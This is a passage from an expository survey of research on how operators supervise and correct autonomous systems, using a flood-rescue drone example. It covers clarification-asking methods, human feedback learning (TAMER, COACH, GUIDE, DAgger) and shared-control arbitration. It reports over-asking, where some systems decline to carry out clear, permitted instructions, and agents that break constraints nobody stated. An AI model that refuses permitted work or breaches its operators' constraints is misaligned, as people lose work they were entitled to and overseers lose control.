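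KnowNo asked for help 10 to 24 per cent less than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with, but it still asked often. A robot arm sorting toy food, with a target success rate of 75 per cent, needed help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87 per cent of its tasks but completed only 76 per cent. These figures can differ because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the gripper will hold. The guarantee also assumes that the text description given to the model includes everything relevant in the scene.

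KnowNo asks whenever more than one action remains, however long the answer will take. It counts a wasted flight and an injury as one failure each. In the flood, a designer would have to combine KnowNo with something like the rule for asking, which weighs the stakes and the delay.

The guarantee also requires the new situations to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose the designers calibrated the drones during a dry summer exercise. In the flood, half the landmarks are under water, and the model could score the correct action below 0.08 in 30 per cent of situations instead of 15. The drones would give no sign of the higher failure rate. Even without such a shift, the 85 per cent is an average, so a system can meet it while failing in most night rescues if those are rare.

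Derner writes that the guarantee "does not survive a change of domain", but his results suggest that the damage is sometimes small. He calibrated a conformal rule similar to KnowNo's on household instructions, then applied it unchanged to a factory robot and an indoor delivery robot. Its average loss there was 0.053, nearly the same as his own system's 0.052. On a third set, of smart-home instructions by other authors, it did slightly better than his system, though not significantly. But nearly every method he tested had lower losses on the new instructions than on the household ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier, and a flood would probably be a harder test.

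### Experiments on asking since KnowNo

Derner's system, CATWAY, has a language model classify an instruction ten times, each time as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The model also rates the instruction for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. CATWAY combines the answers into probabilities and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Derner tested it with three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, against 0.57 for a prompt that included the losses and 0.83 for a plain prompt. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests.

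Because of this caution, CATWAY carried out only 72 per cent of the clear household instructions, compared with 92 per cent for the plain prompt. Derner had also fitted CATWAY to 432 labelled examples, an advantage the prompts lacked. On each new set outside household instructions, it significantly beat the prompt with stated losses in only two of six model set-ups. Each decision takes eleven calls to the model, which might use up much of the time an operator needs in a short intervention window. A version with two calls had a household loss of 0.33. All of these were decisions about text, made without moving a robot.

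For software agents, the kind of information that is missing seems to matter a great deal. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 computer tasks either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in four software set-ups, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals reduced the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced it by only 2.1 points, but they reduced the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73.0 points.

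The figure for goals overstates the harm because the experiment left the agents' questions unanswered, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing. The figure for constraints is more worrying, even though it partly reflects rules that nobody had told the agent. An operator notices when a drone stops before finishing its search, but if it finishes by flying through the helicopter corridor she forgot to mention, she may not find out until much later. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the violations.

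*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task, then supplied it in a message after the agent had completed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of actions. On a set of short tasks using software tools, they recorded how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

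| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly all its work, while one that lacks a data source can still do some useful work and may find the source itself. In the asking rule, the harm from delaying a question is therefore greatest at the start of a task with an unclear goal.

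Gulati and colleagues also conclude that a clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none, but their figures do not support this as a general rule. On one set of coding tasks, supplying the goal 90 per cent of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. On a set of office tasks, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. The steep decline in the table comes from only 18 combinations of task and model.

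Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions during the office tasks. The models asked in 52, 23 and 0 per cent of sessions. The two that asked did so about halfway through on average, which is late for a question about the goal.

Asking more often did not guarantee better results. The model that asked in 52 per cent of sessions succeeded in 3 per cent, while the one that asked in 23 per cent succeeded in 11 per cent. This only hints that the quality of the question matters, because the models differ in other ways. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. So during training they reward a model for asking about ambiguous queries and answering clear ones, and for asking questions whose replies make the correct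 answer more likely. *LHAW* (2026), the benchmark from which Gulati and colleagues took their tasks, measures how much performance improves per question, which is a sensible figure to report when the operator has little attention to spare.

A good question should also be easy to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticises KnowNo for deciding when to ask without considering how hard the question is for the user. It proposes choosing questions that narrow down the options quickly and suit the way people think. The operator can answer "road bridge or footbridge?" at a glance. If the system offered two sets of map coordinates instead, they would distinguish the options just as well, but she would have to look them up.

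### When the system is confident and wrong

The rule for asking uses the system's own estimate of p, even though the system's judgement is what is in doubt. Suppose the software assigns a probability of 97 per cent to the wrong boat. The expected loss is then calculated as 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 for the interruption alone, so the drone will not ask even if the operator could answer instantly. This failure to ask when confidently wrong is the main objection to relying on a system's own questions, and it applies to any method that starts from the system's confidence.

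There is some evidence that language models have trouble judging when to ask a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training, which mostly rewards models for answering questions and gives them little practice in judging when they need to ask one. In Derner's calibration data, each instruction was classified ten times, and all ten classifications agreed for 74 to 98 per cent of instructions, depending on the model set-up. Some of this agreement is to be expected because many of the instructions were clear, but votes that are nearly always unanimous give the system little help in telling a sound judgement from a lucky guess.

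Calibration partly deals with overconfidence, but when the overconfidence shows up during calibration, the robot ends up asking too many questions. If a model is confidently wrong in 20 per cent of the calibration set and the designers will accept 15 per cent failures, KnowNo's threshold has to fall almost to zero. Nearly every option then stays in the prediction set, so the robot asks nearly every time. Derner saw a similar effect when he used the vote alone. Two of his six model set-ups asked about every instruction that all ten classifications had called clear, and never carried out a clear instruction. Calibration does much less about overconfidence that appears only in new conditions.

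A system can also look for evidence beyond the model's stated confidence. For one of those two set-ups, adding the ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk reduced the average loss on smart-home instructions from 0.490 to 0.091. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that receives the same request several times, with the objects in the scene listed in a different order each time. If the robot's plan changes with the order, the request is probably ambiguous, even if the model seemed sure every time. The check fails if the model makes the same mistake in every order.

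Designers can also require the system to ask before any action that would be hard to undo, however confident it is. This avoids the objection for those actions, but it can create a backlog like the one Waymo's confirmation requests caused in San Francisco.

These replies work best for unclear instructions and scenes, where the software already has the ambiguous input. They help little when nobody mentioned a rule or when the goal changed after take-off. Better calibration will not let a drone on the north bank detect that the care home has lost its generator, so the operator needs a way to send that correction without waiting for the system to ask.

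### How much time and certainty there is

The kind of decision determines whether a person should answer questions, plan jointly with the system or stay out of it. In *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership*, Metcalfe, Perelman and colleagues (2021) propose three factors that should set the person's role. Madison and colleagues summarise these as the complexity of the task, the time available for the decision and the certainty of the information. People may not need AI for a simple task with reliable information and plenty of time. Most tasks call for some combination of people and AI, in which the AI searches large amounts of data and explores many possible outcomes, while people contribute common sense and deal with ethical dilemmas.

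The account might divide the work in the flood like this:

| Decision | Complexity | Time | Certainty | Role for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a power line | Low | Seconds | High | None until the drone has stopped |
| Deciding who recharges the batteries | Low | Hours | High | Decides without AI |
| Choosing the order in which to search the roofs | High | An hour | Low | Plans with the software and adds what callers have told her |
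| Choosing which boat to follow | Low | Seconds | Low | Answers a question while the drone keeps both boats in view |

The table shows why a single setting for the whole operation, such as "human in the loop", would suit some of these decisions badly. The same operator should take no part in braking but be closely involved in planning the search.

The three factors are an incomplete guide to design. They leave out the stakes, which matter as much as the chance of error in the rule for asking. A drone choosing between two boats needs more help if one of them is sinking, even when the complexity, time and certainty are the same. A designer also can't tell from the factors how many seconds are too few or how much certainty is enough. In 2024, Madison and colleagues still listed as an open research problem how people's roles should change as tasks become more complex, urgent and uncertain.

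Designers can also change how much time and uncertainty there is. If the drone climbs to keep both boats in view, the operator has about 20 more seconds, and her answer removes the uncertainty about which boat she meant. If a third boat then appears, she can use the remaining time to decide whether to send another drone.

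## Feedback and corrections that change what the system is trying to do

The operator often has to correct a drone without being prompted. If she has time to type an order, she can say exactly what has changed. But often she has only a second or two, and her input is a low score or a shove on the control stick. The software then has to infer what she wants from very little information.

If a drone flying to a roof passes closer to a power line than its operator likes, each way she can object gives the software different information.

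| What she does | What the software can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the flight a low score | The last few seconds were worse than she wanted | What was wrong, and what would have been better |
| Takes the stick and flies round the line | The right action in this position | Her reason, and so the right action in a different position |
| Nudges the planned path away from the line | She prefers the new path to the old one | Which difference between the two paths she cares about |
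| Says "keep away from the power lines" | Which feature of the flight matters | How far away, at what cost and for how long |

### Scoring the system while it acts

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, replaced the formula with a person who watched the software and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict how the person would score each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. It does not add up future scores, because a person who approves of an action has usually considered where it leads.

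Nine people trained TAMER, which learns from human scoring, to play Tetris. By the third game it was clearing an average of about 66 lines, far more than any other method in Knox and Stone's comparison had managed that early. A genetic algorithm eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines a game, but it took 3,000 games to get there and learned nothing in the first 500. Human scoring made early learning much faster, though TAMER's play stayed far below the genetic algorithm's best. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve TAMER's play any further.

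A trainer's score always arrives after the action that prompted it. This hardly matters in Tetris, where each piece takes more than a second to place. In Knox and Stone's other test, a simulated car had to rock its way out of a valley, and the software chose a new action every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer pressed a key, the software had already chosen another action. TAMER therefore divides the credit for a score among recent steps, according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one.

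For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the key press comes exactly at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, because the assumed delay is at least 0.2 seconds. The step before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

TAMER treats a score as a rating of the action alone, but people's scores also depend on what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to cross a grid without stepping on forbidden squares. In the final round, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the dog's first step received an average score of 9.8 from participants whose dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden squares, and −18.3 from those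 whose dog had taken the roundabout route all along.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH on this finding. It treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than what the software would usually do in that situation. As a good action becomes usual, its advantage falls towards zero, so the trainer can stop praising it and the software will keep doing it. TAMER can go wrong when the trainer gives less praise. In one test, a trainer gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later gave it only one, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove off.

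COACH accounts for the delay in a trainer's feedback by crediting each score to the action the robot took a fixed time earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that. On a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the fixed time was about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary scores, the credit halved with roughly every 0.45 seconds further back. The trainer could also give a stronger reward whose credit took nearly four minutes to halve, which was useful for approving a whole manoeuvre. One of COACH's inventors taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only three of them. A more typical trainer might get different results.

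Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH could settle on poor behaviour even when the scores measured advantage, as the method assumes. They proved that a modified version converges. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended TAMER to work from images, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version of COACH that learned from raw pixels in Minecraft.

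### GUIDE

Key presses give only coarse feedback, and choosing the right key can distract the trainer. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) lets the trainer move a cursor along a scale from −1 to 1 while the software acts. The system reads the cursor at every step and adds its value to the game's own reward. A separate neural network learns to predict the trainer's scores, then supplies them when the trainer leaves so that the software can go on learning.

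Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on three games. In Bowling, the software chose where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it had up to 15 seconds to search a maze, seeing only the parts it had already explored. In Hide-and-Seek, it had to catch a moving opponent in a maze. Fifty adults, none of whom had any training in the games or the algorithms, each guided the software for ten minutes per game, and the network then took over for another ten. (Ji and Chen, who later reused the data, give five minutes of guidance for Bowling.)

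In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than the same learning algorithm achieved without a person, and it reached the unaided algorithm's level in half the training time. GUIDE made little difference in Bowling. The fifteen participants with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests trained better AI players than the group as a whole, and people with faster reflexes tended to train the software better for Hide-and-Seek.

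GUIDE handles delay by shifting scores back by a fixed time, two seconds for Bowling and one second for the mazes. Zhang and colleagues chose these values by trying the games themselves. A fixed shift is reasonable when one person is watching one player closely. The operator in the flood example is watching six drones and might take 15 seconds to notice that one has gone wrong. At 5 metres a second, the drone would have flown 75 metres by then, and a one-second shift would attach her low score to the wrong part of the flight.

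The cursor always has a position, which is another problem for a busy operator. If she leaves it at 0.6 and answers the phone for several minutes, GUIDE treats whatever the drone does in that time as approved. TAMER avoids this by learning nothing when the trainer presses no key, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Continuous scoring also limits the operator to one drone at a time. It would suit an exercise before the flood season much better than an actual flood.

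### Taking over to show the right action

The operator can take the stick and demonstrate what the drone should have done, which a low score doesn't show. The simplest way to learn from human control is to record a person doing the task and train the software to copy the recording. But good pilots seldom get into difficulty, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it.

Suppose a drone trained in this way makes a mistake on one step in a hundred. After its first mistake, it is somewhere the recordings never covered, and it never gets back on course. Over a flight of 100 steps, it spends an average of about 37 steps off course. If it could recover by the next step, the average would be only one. Over 200 steps, the figures are about 114 and 2, so doubling the length of the flight roughly triples the number of extra steps the drone spends off course because it can't recover.

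DAgger, a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples. The software acts, and an expert labels each situation it got into with the action the expert would have taken. The designers add these labels to the training data, retrain the software and repeat the process. The new examples come from the software's own mistakes, so they cover the situations where it needs help.

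Labelling is awkward for people, though. A drone pilot would have to say exactly how far to push the stick while the drone isn't responding to it. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a 2019 variant, lets the person decide when to take over. She watches the drone, takes control when it gets into trouble, flies it back to a good position and hands back control. The software learns from the stretches she flew.

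Software that only copies its trainer is unlikely to become much better than the trainer. HIL-SERL, a 2024 system from the University of California, Berkeley, therefore combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning on real robot arms. The arm practises the task, a classifier detects success from camera images, and a person takes over when the arm gets stuck. Because the arm learns from its own attempts as well as the person's corrections, it can find a faster movement than the one the person showed it.

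*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that methods combining several kinds of human input need either reinforcement learning or advance information about the tasks a person might have in mind. Reinforcement learning requires the system to practise. A robot arm in a laboratory can drop the same part fifty times while it learns, but a drone practising over a flooded town could hit power lines, so most of its learning has to happen beforehand or in simulation.

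Takeovers also need a person who can do the task, and Bainbridge's argument about decaying skill applies to anyone who usually just watches. Knox and Stone point out that some machines are too hard for most people to control, or have too many moving parts for a simple set of controls, but that these people can still tell whether the machine is doing well. If an operator has never flown a drone by hand, their score of its flight might be more reliable than their demonstration of how to fly it.

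The operator's reaction time also affects what the system can learn from a takeover. In the earlier power line example, the drone flew more than 30 metres before she had decided what to do. If she still manages to take over, the recording will show how to escape from a position very close to the line, but not how to stay out of it. The designers could treat the seconds before each takeover as examples of what to avoid, but they would have to guess how many seconds to include, which is the same credit problem that TAMER has with key presses.

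### A push as evidence about the goal

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep pushing it down until the task is over. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that this wastes information. People usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence that the robot is working towards the wrong goal.

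The method describes the goal as a list of features, such as the mug's height above the table, each weighted by how much it matters. It learns in four steps.

1. The robot plans the path with the lowest total cost under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It treats the bent path as the one the person wants.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and finds the difference.
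4. It adjusts the weights and plans the rest of the task again.

With weights that represent costs, the adjustment is

new weights = old weights − step size × change in features

where the change is the corrected path's features minus the planned path's. (Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule for rewards, which turns the minus before the step size into a plus.) If the corrected path has less of something, the weight on it rises, and the robot avoids it more from then on.

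Suppose the drone's features are path length and closeness to power lines, and its cost weights are (1, 0), so it takes the shortest path and ignores the lines. The operator pushes its path away from a line. The corrected path is 2 units longer and has 3 units less closeness, a change of (+2, −3). With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

(1, 0) − 0.1 × (+2, −3) = (0.8, 0.3)

After a person pushes it away from one power line, the drone penalizes flying close to any power line, so it will avoid the next one too. A robot that only yielded to the push would need another push at every line.

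One correction may not be enough, however. Under the new weights, the longer path still costs 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.7 more than the original, so if these were the only two paths, the drone would go back to the one she had just rejected. A second identical push would bring the weights to (0.6, 0.6), and the drone would then take the longer path.

Bajcsy and colleagues ran a user study in which they gave a robot arm the wrong goal and asked participants to correct it by hand. In separate tasks, participants had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table and keep it away from a laptop. In all three, people pushed for less time and with less effort when the arm learned from them than when it returned to its old path. Each movement lasted about 15 seconds, so the arm learned quickly enough to help during the task. But the researchers had chosen the features in advance and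 shown participants what to aim for, so the study doesn't test what happens when a person pushes for a reason those features don't cover.

The flood would provide such reasons. If the drone's features include altitude but nothing about power lines, a push up and over a line will teach it to fly higher everywhere. The software has to attribute the push to a feature it already has, and the update rule includes no way to detect that the right one is missing.

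### When a correction changes too much

In the power line example, the weight on path length fell from 1 to 0.8, which the operator may not have intended. She accepted a longer flight to avoid the line, but she didn't say that distance matters less in general. With only two features, the drop does little harm. The choice of path depends on the ratio of the weights, so the drone will just accept slightly longer detours to avoid lines.

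This becomes a problem when there is a third feature. Suppose the drone also has a weight of 0.5 on flying through rain. Before the push, it would fly one extra unit of distance to avoid two units of rain. After the push, it will do so to avoid only 1.6 units. The push therefore makes it take longer detours around showers and use more battery, even though the correction had nothing to do with rain.

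Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. It is common with robot arms, because a person who pushes an arm down towards a table may also tip the cup. They address it by assuming that the person means to change one feature at a time. The software updates only the weight of the feature the correction most likely targeted, which is roughly the one that changed most. In the drone's case, closeness changed by 3 and path length by 2, so the software updates only the closeness weight, and the weights become (1, 0.3). The rain is unaffected.

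This caution slows learning. With the weight on distance still at 1, the longer path's cost is 1.1 higher than the original's after one push and 0.2 higher after two. The drone needs three pushes before it prefers the longer path, compared with two under the original rule. A larger step size would speed up learning, but an accidental push would then do more damage.

The choice of feature also depends on the units the designers use to measure each one. If they recorded path length in units half the size, the same detour would count as 4, and the software would infer that the operator wanted a longer flight. Losey and colleagues put all features on a common scale to make such comparisons possible, but someone still has to choose the scale. A person can also mean two things at once, which the rule partly allows for because it can pick a different feature at each moment of a long push.

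A single push may also mislead the software without the ones that follow it. Suppose the operator pushes a drone up to clear a line, finds that the roofs are no longer clear on camera, and pushes it back down a little. If the software learns from each push separately, it learns to fly higher and then to fly lower. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that treating corrections as independent loses information, and proposes learning from the whole sequence. Together, the two pushes show that she wants just enough height to clear the line. However, the software has to wait for the later pushes before it can make full use of the first.

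### Corrections in words

An operator's words can identify which feature she wants to correct. If she says "keep away from the power lines" as she pushes, the software can raise the weight on closeness to the lines and leave the weight on path length unchanged, without having to guess from how much the push changed each feature. The push still indicates roughly how far away she wants the drone to be, which her words don't specify, so a designer could reasonably use the words to choose the feature and the push to set the amount.

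In 2009, Knox and Stone gave two reasons for preferring scores to verbal advice. First, software couldn't understand ordinary language, so most systems required people to write their advice in a programming language. Second, a trainer may know that the software has done badly without being able to say why. Language models have largely solved the first problem, but the second remains, and time pressure makes it worse. An operator who sees a drone behaving oddly can give it a low score or stop it before she has worked out the reason.

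Short spoken corrections can also be ambiguous. "Lower" could refer to the drone's height or its speed, and the meaning of "not that one" depends on what the drone was doing when the speaker began, which may have changed by the time she finishes. The software has to match the words to an earlier moment, as TAMER does with a key press, but speaking a sentence takes longer than pressing a key.

*Yell At Your Robot*, which Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues published in 2024, describes a way to use spoken corrections both immediately and later. One model watches the task and issues short commands in words, and a second model turns each command into movements of the robot's arms. When a person speaks, her words replace the first model's command straight away. The system also stores the correction and later trains the first model on it, so that next time it may issue the better command by itself.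 (Text corrections to software agents raise further problems, because an agent may be in the middle of a long chain of actions when the message arrives.)

### How long a correction should last

A push shows that the person wants something to be different now, but not whether the change should last. If the arm returns to its old path afterward, the push has no lasting effect. DAgger adds every label to the training data, so each one has a permanent effect. The method of Bajcsy and colleagues is in between, because it keeps the new weights for the rest of the current task. Losey and colleagues note that a person's objectives can change from one task to the next and even from day to day, which is a good reason not to carry every correction over.

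A correction can also carry over to other places and other machines in the fleet. Losey and colleagues see it as an advantage of learning weights that after someone pushes a robot arm closer to one table, the arm also moves closer to the next. This saves a second push if the person wants the arm close to both tables, but otherwise it creates a new mistake.

| Correction in the flood | How long it should hold | Which drones |
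|---|---|---|
| Climb, because a helicopter is passing | Until the helicopter has gone | Those near the helicopter |
| Skip the Mill Street roof | Until a new report puts someone there | All six |
| Stay 20 metres from power lines | The whole operation, and probably the next one | All six |
| Search the south bank first | Until the care home is empty | All six |
| Fly lower, because this camera is misted up | Until someone wipes the lens | One |

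The operator could make all five with similar movements or equally short phrases. They differ in her reason for making them, which a drone usually can't see. Repetition gives some evidence of the reason. If she pushes three different drones away from three different lines, she probably has a standing preference, but a single climb near a helicopter could have many explanations.

If the software treats a lasting correction as temporary, the drone repeats its mistake and she has to correct it again, which is tiring, but she can see it happening. She may never find out that the software has treated a temporary correction as lasting. A drone that climbed for the helicopter at ten o'clock might still be flying too high to spot people at noon, and by then she will have forgotten the helicopter. When the software can't tell whether a correction is meant to last, it is usually safer for the correction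 to expire at the end of the task.

There are exceptions, because some mistakes are too dangerous to repeat. A correction about power lines should probably stay in force until the operator cancels it, because hitting one could destroy the drone. The software can use the rule for asking, which also depends on the stakes, to decide how long a correction should last. It applies the correction at once and waits until the operator has a quiet moment to ask, "Should all the drones do this from now on?" The delay does almost no harm, because the drone is already doing what she wanted.

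The operator also needs a readable record of any lasting change and a way to undo it. A weight of 0.3 on closeness to power lines would mean little to her, whereas "all drones: stay 20 metres from power lines, since 10.14" would show her what she had changed. When DAgger is used to train a neural network, the correction is spread across the network's parameters, so removing it may mean retraining the network without that example.

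### Hurried and inconsistent input

All of these methods assume that the person's input reflects what she wants, at least on average. But a hurried person presses the wrong key or reacts to the wrong drone, and her standards change as she watches. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the scores from GUIDE's fifty participants and found that people often scored similar behaviour very differently, especially in the maze games. They suggest that trainers reward any exploration at first and later expect the software to head for the target. Their plots show the inconsistency but can't show its cause, which could also be fatigue or inattention.

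Inconsistent scores are a problem for GUIDE's second network, which is trained to predict the score itself. Suppose an operator training a drone gives a careful pass over a roof 0.6 and a careless one 0.2 in the first minute. Eight minutes later she expects more, and gives the same two kinds of pass 0.1 and −0.3. If these scores are used unadjusted, the network is trained to predict a higher score for an early careless pass than for a late careful one, even though she preferred the careful pass by the same margin both times.

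Ji and Chen therefore train on comparisons instead of scores. Their method takes ten consecutive scores, which cover about five seconds, and compares every pair, for 45 comparisons in total. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, it records no preference. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons, so that behaviour the trainer preferred gets a higher predicted reward. Trainers do no extra work, because the comparisons come from scores they have already given.

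When Ji and Chen used data from the fifteen trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, comparing nearby scores led to better play than GUIDE in all three games after the trainers had left. With data from all fifty trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. The method corrects for drift in a trainer's standard over several minutes, but not for careless scoring.

Ji and Chen add a voting step. They train a separate reward model for each of the fifty people, compare each pair of behaviours with every model, and use the share of votes as the new label. This version performed best with either group of trainers, and in the two maze games it even beat a reward that experts designed by hand. Simply pooling everyone's data worked well in Bowling but less well in the mazes, where people's scores conflicted more.

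The operator in the school doesn't have forty-nine colleagues whose votes could outweigh her mistakes. A designer could collect votes during exercises and use them to set sensible starting weights for the drones, but during the flood the software has only her input. It can still compare her scores within short windows, ignore small differences and limit how far one push can move a weight. Each of these measures makes accidental input less harmful but also slows the software's response to deliberate input.

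Inconsistent feedback is hardest to handle when it reflects a real change in the operator's goal. At half past nine, the operator starts to mark down flights over the north bank that she approved of at nine, because the care home has lost its generator. Software that filters noise could treat this as fatigue or a drifting standard, and a vote among earlier trainers would favour the old behaviour. The software can't distinguish a new goal from an error using the scores alone, so she needs a separate control for announcing that the goal has changed. That control must override everything the drones have learned from her that morning about where to search.

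## How control over actions is divided between person and system

Even when the flight software has the right goal, it may choose a different movement from the operator's. If she pushes the stick left just as the software steers right, the drone can only do one thing. Arbitration is the rule that combines the two commands or picks between them. There are three main forms:

- Blending mixes the two commands, so both sides steer all the time.
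- Switching gives one side full control until a handover passes it to the other.
- A veto lets one side act and the other side stop it.

### Blending

The usual rule for blending is a weighted average:

executed command = (1 − a) × operator's command + a × system's command

The value a sets how much control the software has over the drone, from 0, where the operator flies it alone, to 1, where the software does. In the version that the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out in 2013, the software predicts the operator's most likely aim and calculates how it would achieve that aim itself. The value of a rises with the software's confidence in its prediction. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) multiplies this confidence by a second confidence value for the robot's sensors and hardware. If the software has 90 per cent confidence in its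 prediction but only 50 per cent in its camera, which has misted over, a is 0.45.

In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, confidence depended on distance. It was zero beyond some threshold D and rose steadily to 1 as the robot reached the nearest target. This can go wrong when the operator flies past a target on the way to another. Say she is sending a drone east to the care home at 5 metres a second, and it passes 8 metres from the Mill Street roof. If D is 40 metres, confidence is 1 − 8/40 = 0.8. The software treats the roof as her target and commands 5 metres a second north. With a = 0.8, its command gets a weight of 0.8 and hers gets 0.2, so the drone flies north at 4 metres a second and east at 1. That brings it closer to the roof, so a rises further.

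Later designs give the person more ways to keep or regain control. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps a at 0.8 so that the person always has some control, although 0.8 was enough to send this drone towards the wrong roof. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) gives the person more control when no known aim explains their input well. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), the person's share rises when the two commands differ greatly, which lets the person break away. *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person more control when their input is large, such as a hard shove on the stick, or when the software is in an unfamiliar situation. These rules would probably have got the drone past Mill Street, but each adds settings that someone has to tune. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot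 Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes how hard it is to make the rule neither too timid nor too aggressive.

### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

A radio mast stands 20 metres in front of a drone flying forward at 4 metres a second, so the drone will reach it in 5 seconds. The drone can pass on either side if it stays at least 5 metres away. The operator steers left at 3 metres a second, and the software steers right at the same speed.

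| a | Sideways speed | Position on reaching the mast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 m/s left | 15 m to the left |
| 0.25 | 1.5 m/s left | 7.5 m to the left |
| 0.5 | 0 | Hits the mast |
| 0.75 | 1.5 m/s right | 7.5 m to the right |
| 1 | 3 m/s right | 15 m to the right |

Any value of a between one third and two thirds brings the drone too close to the mast. Changing a gradually doesn't solve the problem. If a rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the five seconds, the drone swings out to the left, swings back and hits it.

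A check for disagreement may not catch this either. *BlenDAgger* compares the two commands by cosine similarity, which is 1 for commands in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. These two commands score 0.28 because both also fly the drone forward. The software would catch the disagreement only if it treated a mildly positive score as a serious conflict.

Averaging wrongly assumes that any command between two good ones is also good. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), many of the more elaborate methods represent the person's intention as a bell curve centred on the current input. These methods have a similar weakness, because a bell curve has a single peak and can't represent an intention to pass on either side but not through the middle. A designer can avoid the collision by having the system check the blended command before the drone carries it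 out and, if it is unsafe, follow one of the original commands in full.

### Helping with every plausible aim

Blending also gives little help when the software can't tell which aim is right. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a method that acts without choosing one aim. It gives each possible aim a probability, based on the person's inputs so far. It scores each movement by how well it would serve each aim, then takes the movement with the best average score, weighted by those probabilities.

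For example, a drone has one roof ahead to its left and another ahead to its right. The flight times below are invented, and give the seconds needed to reach each roof.

| Next movement | Cost if she wants the left roof | Cost if she wants the right roof | Average at 50/50 | Average at 90/10 for the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20 | 32 | 26 | 21.2 |
| Straight ahead | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
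| Right | 32 | 20 | 26 | 30.8 |

When the two roofs are equally likely, the drone flies straight ahead, which makes progress towards both. It turns left only when the probability of the left roof is above five sixths. The full method also penalizes departures from the operator's command.

The same approach could deal with the mast if the designers penalize collisions, since flying straight at it would then carry a high penalty whichever side she prefers. Javdani and colleagues used a simple penalty based on distance in their own experiment, without collision avoidance.

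They also calculate the probabilities from the person's inputs alone, ignoring any movement caused by the robot's help. Otherwise the robot would move towards its best guess and then count that movement as evidence for the guess, as happened at Mill Street.

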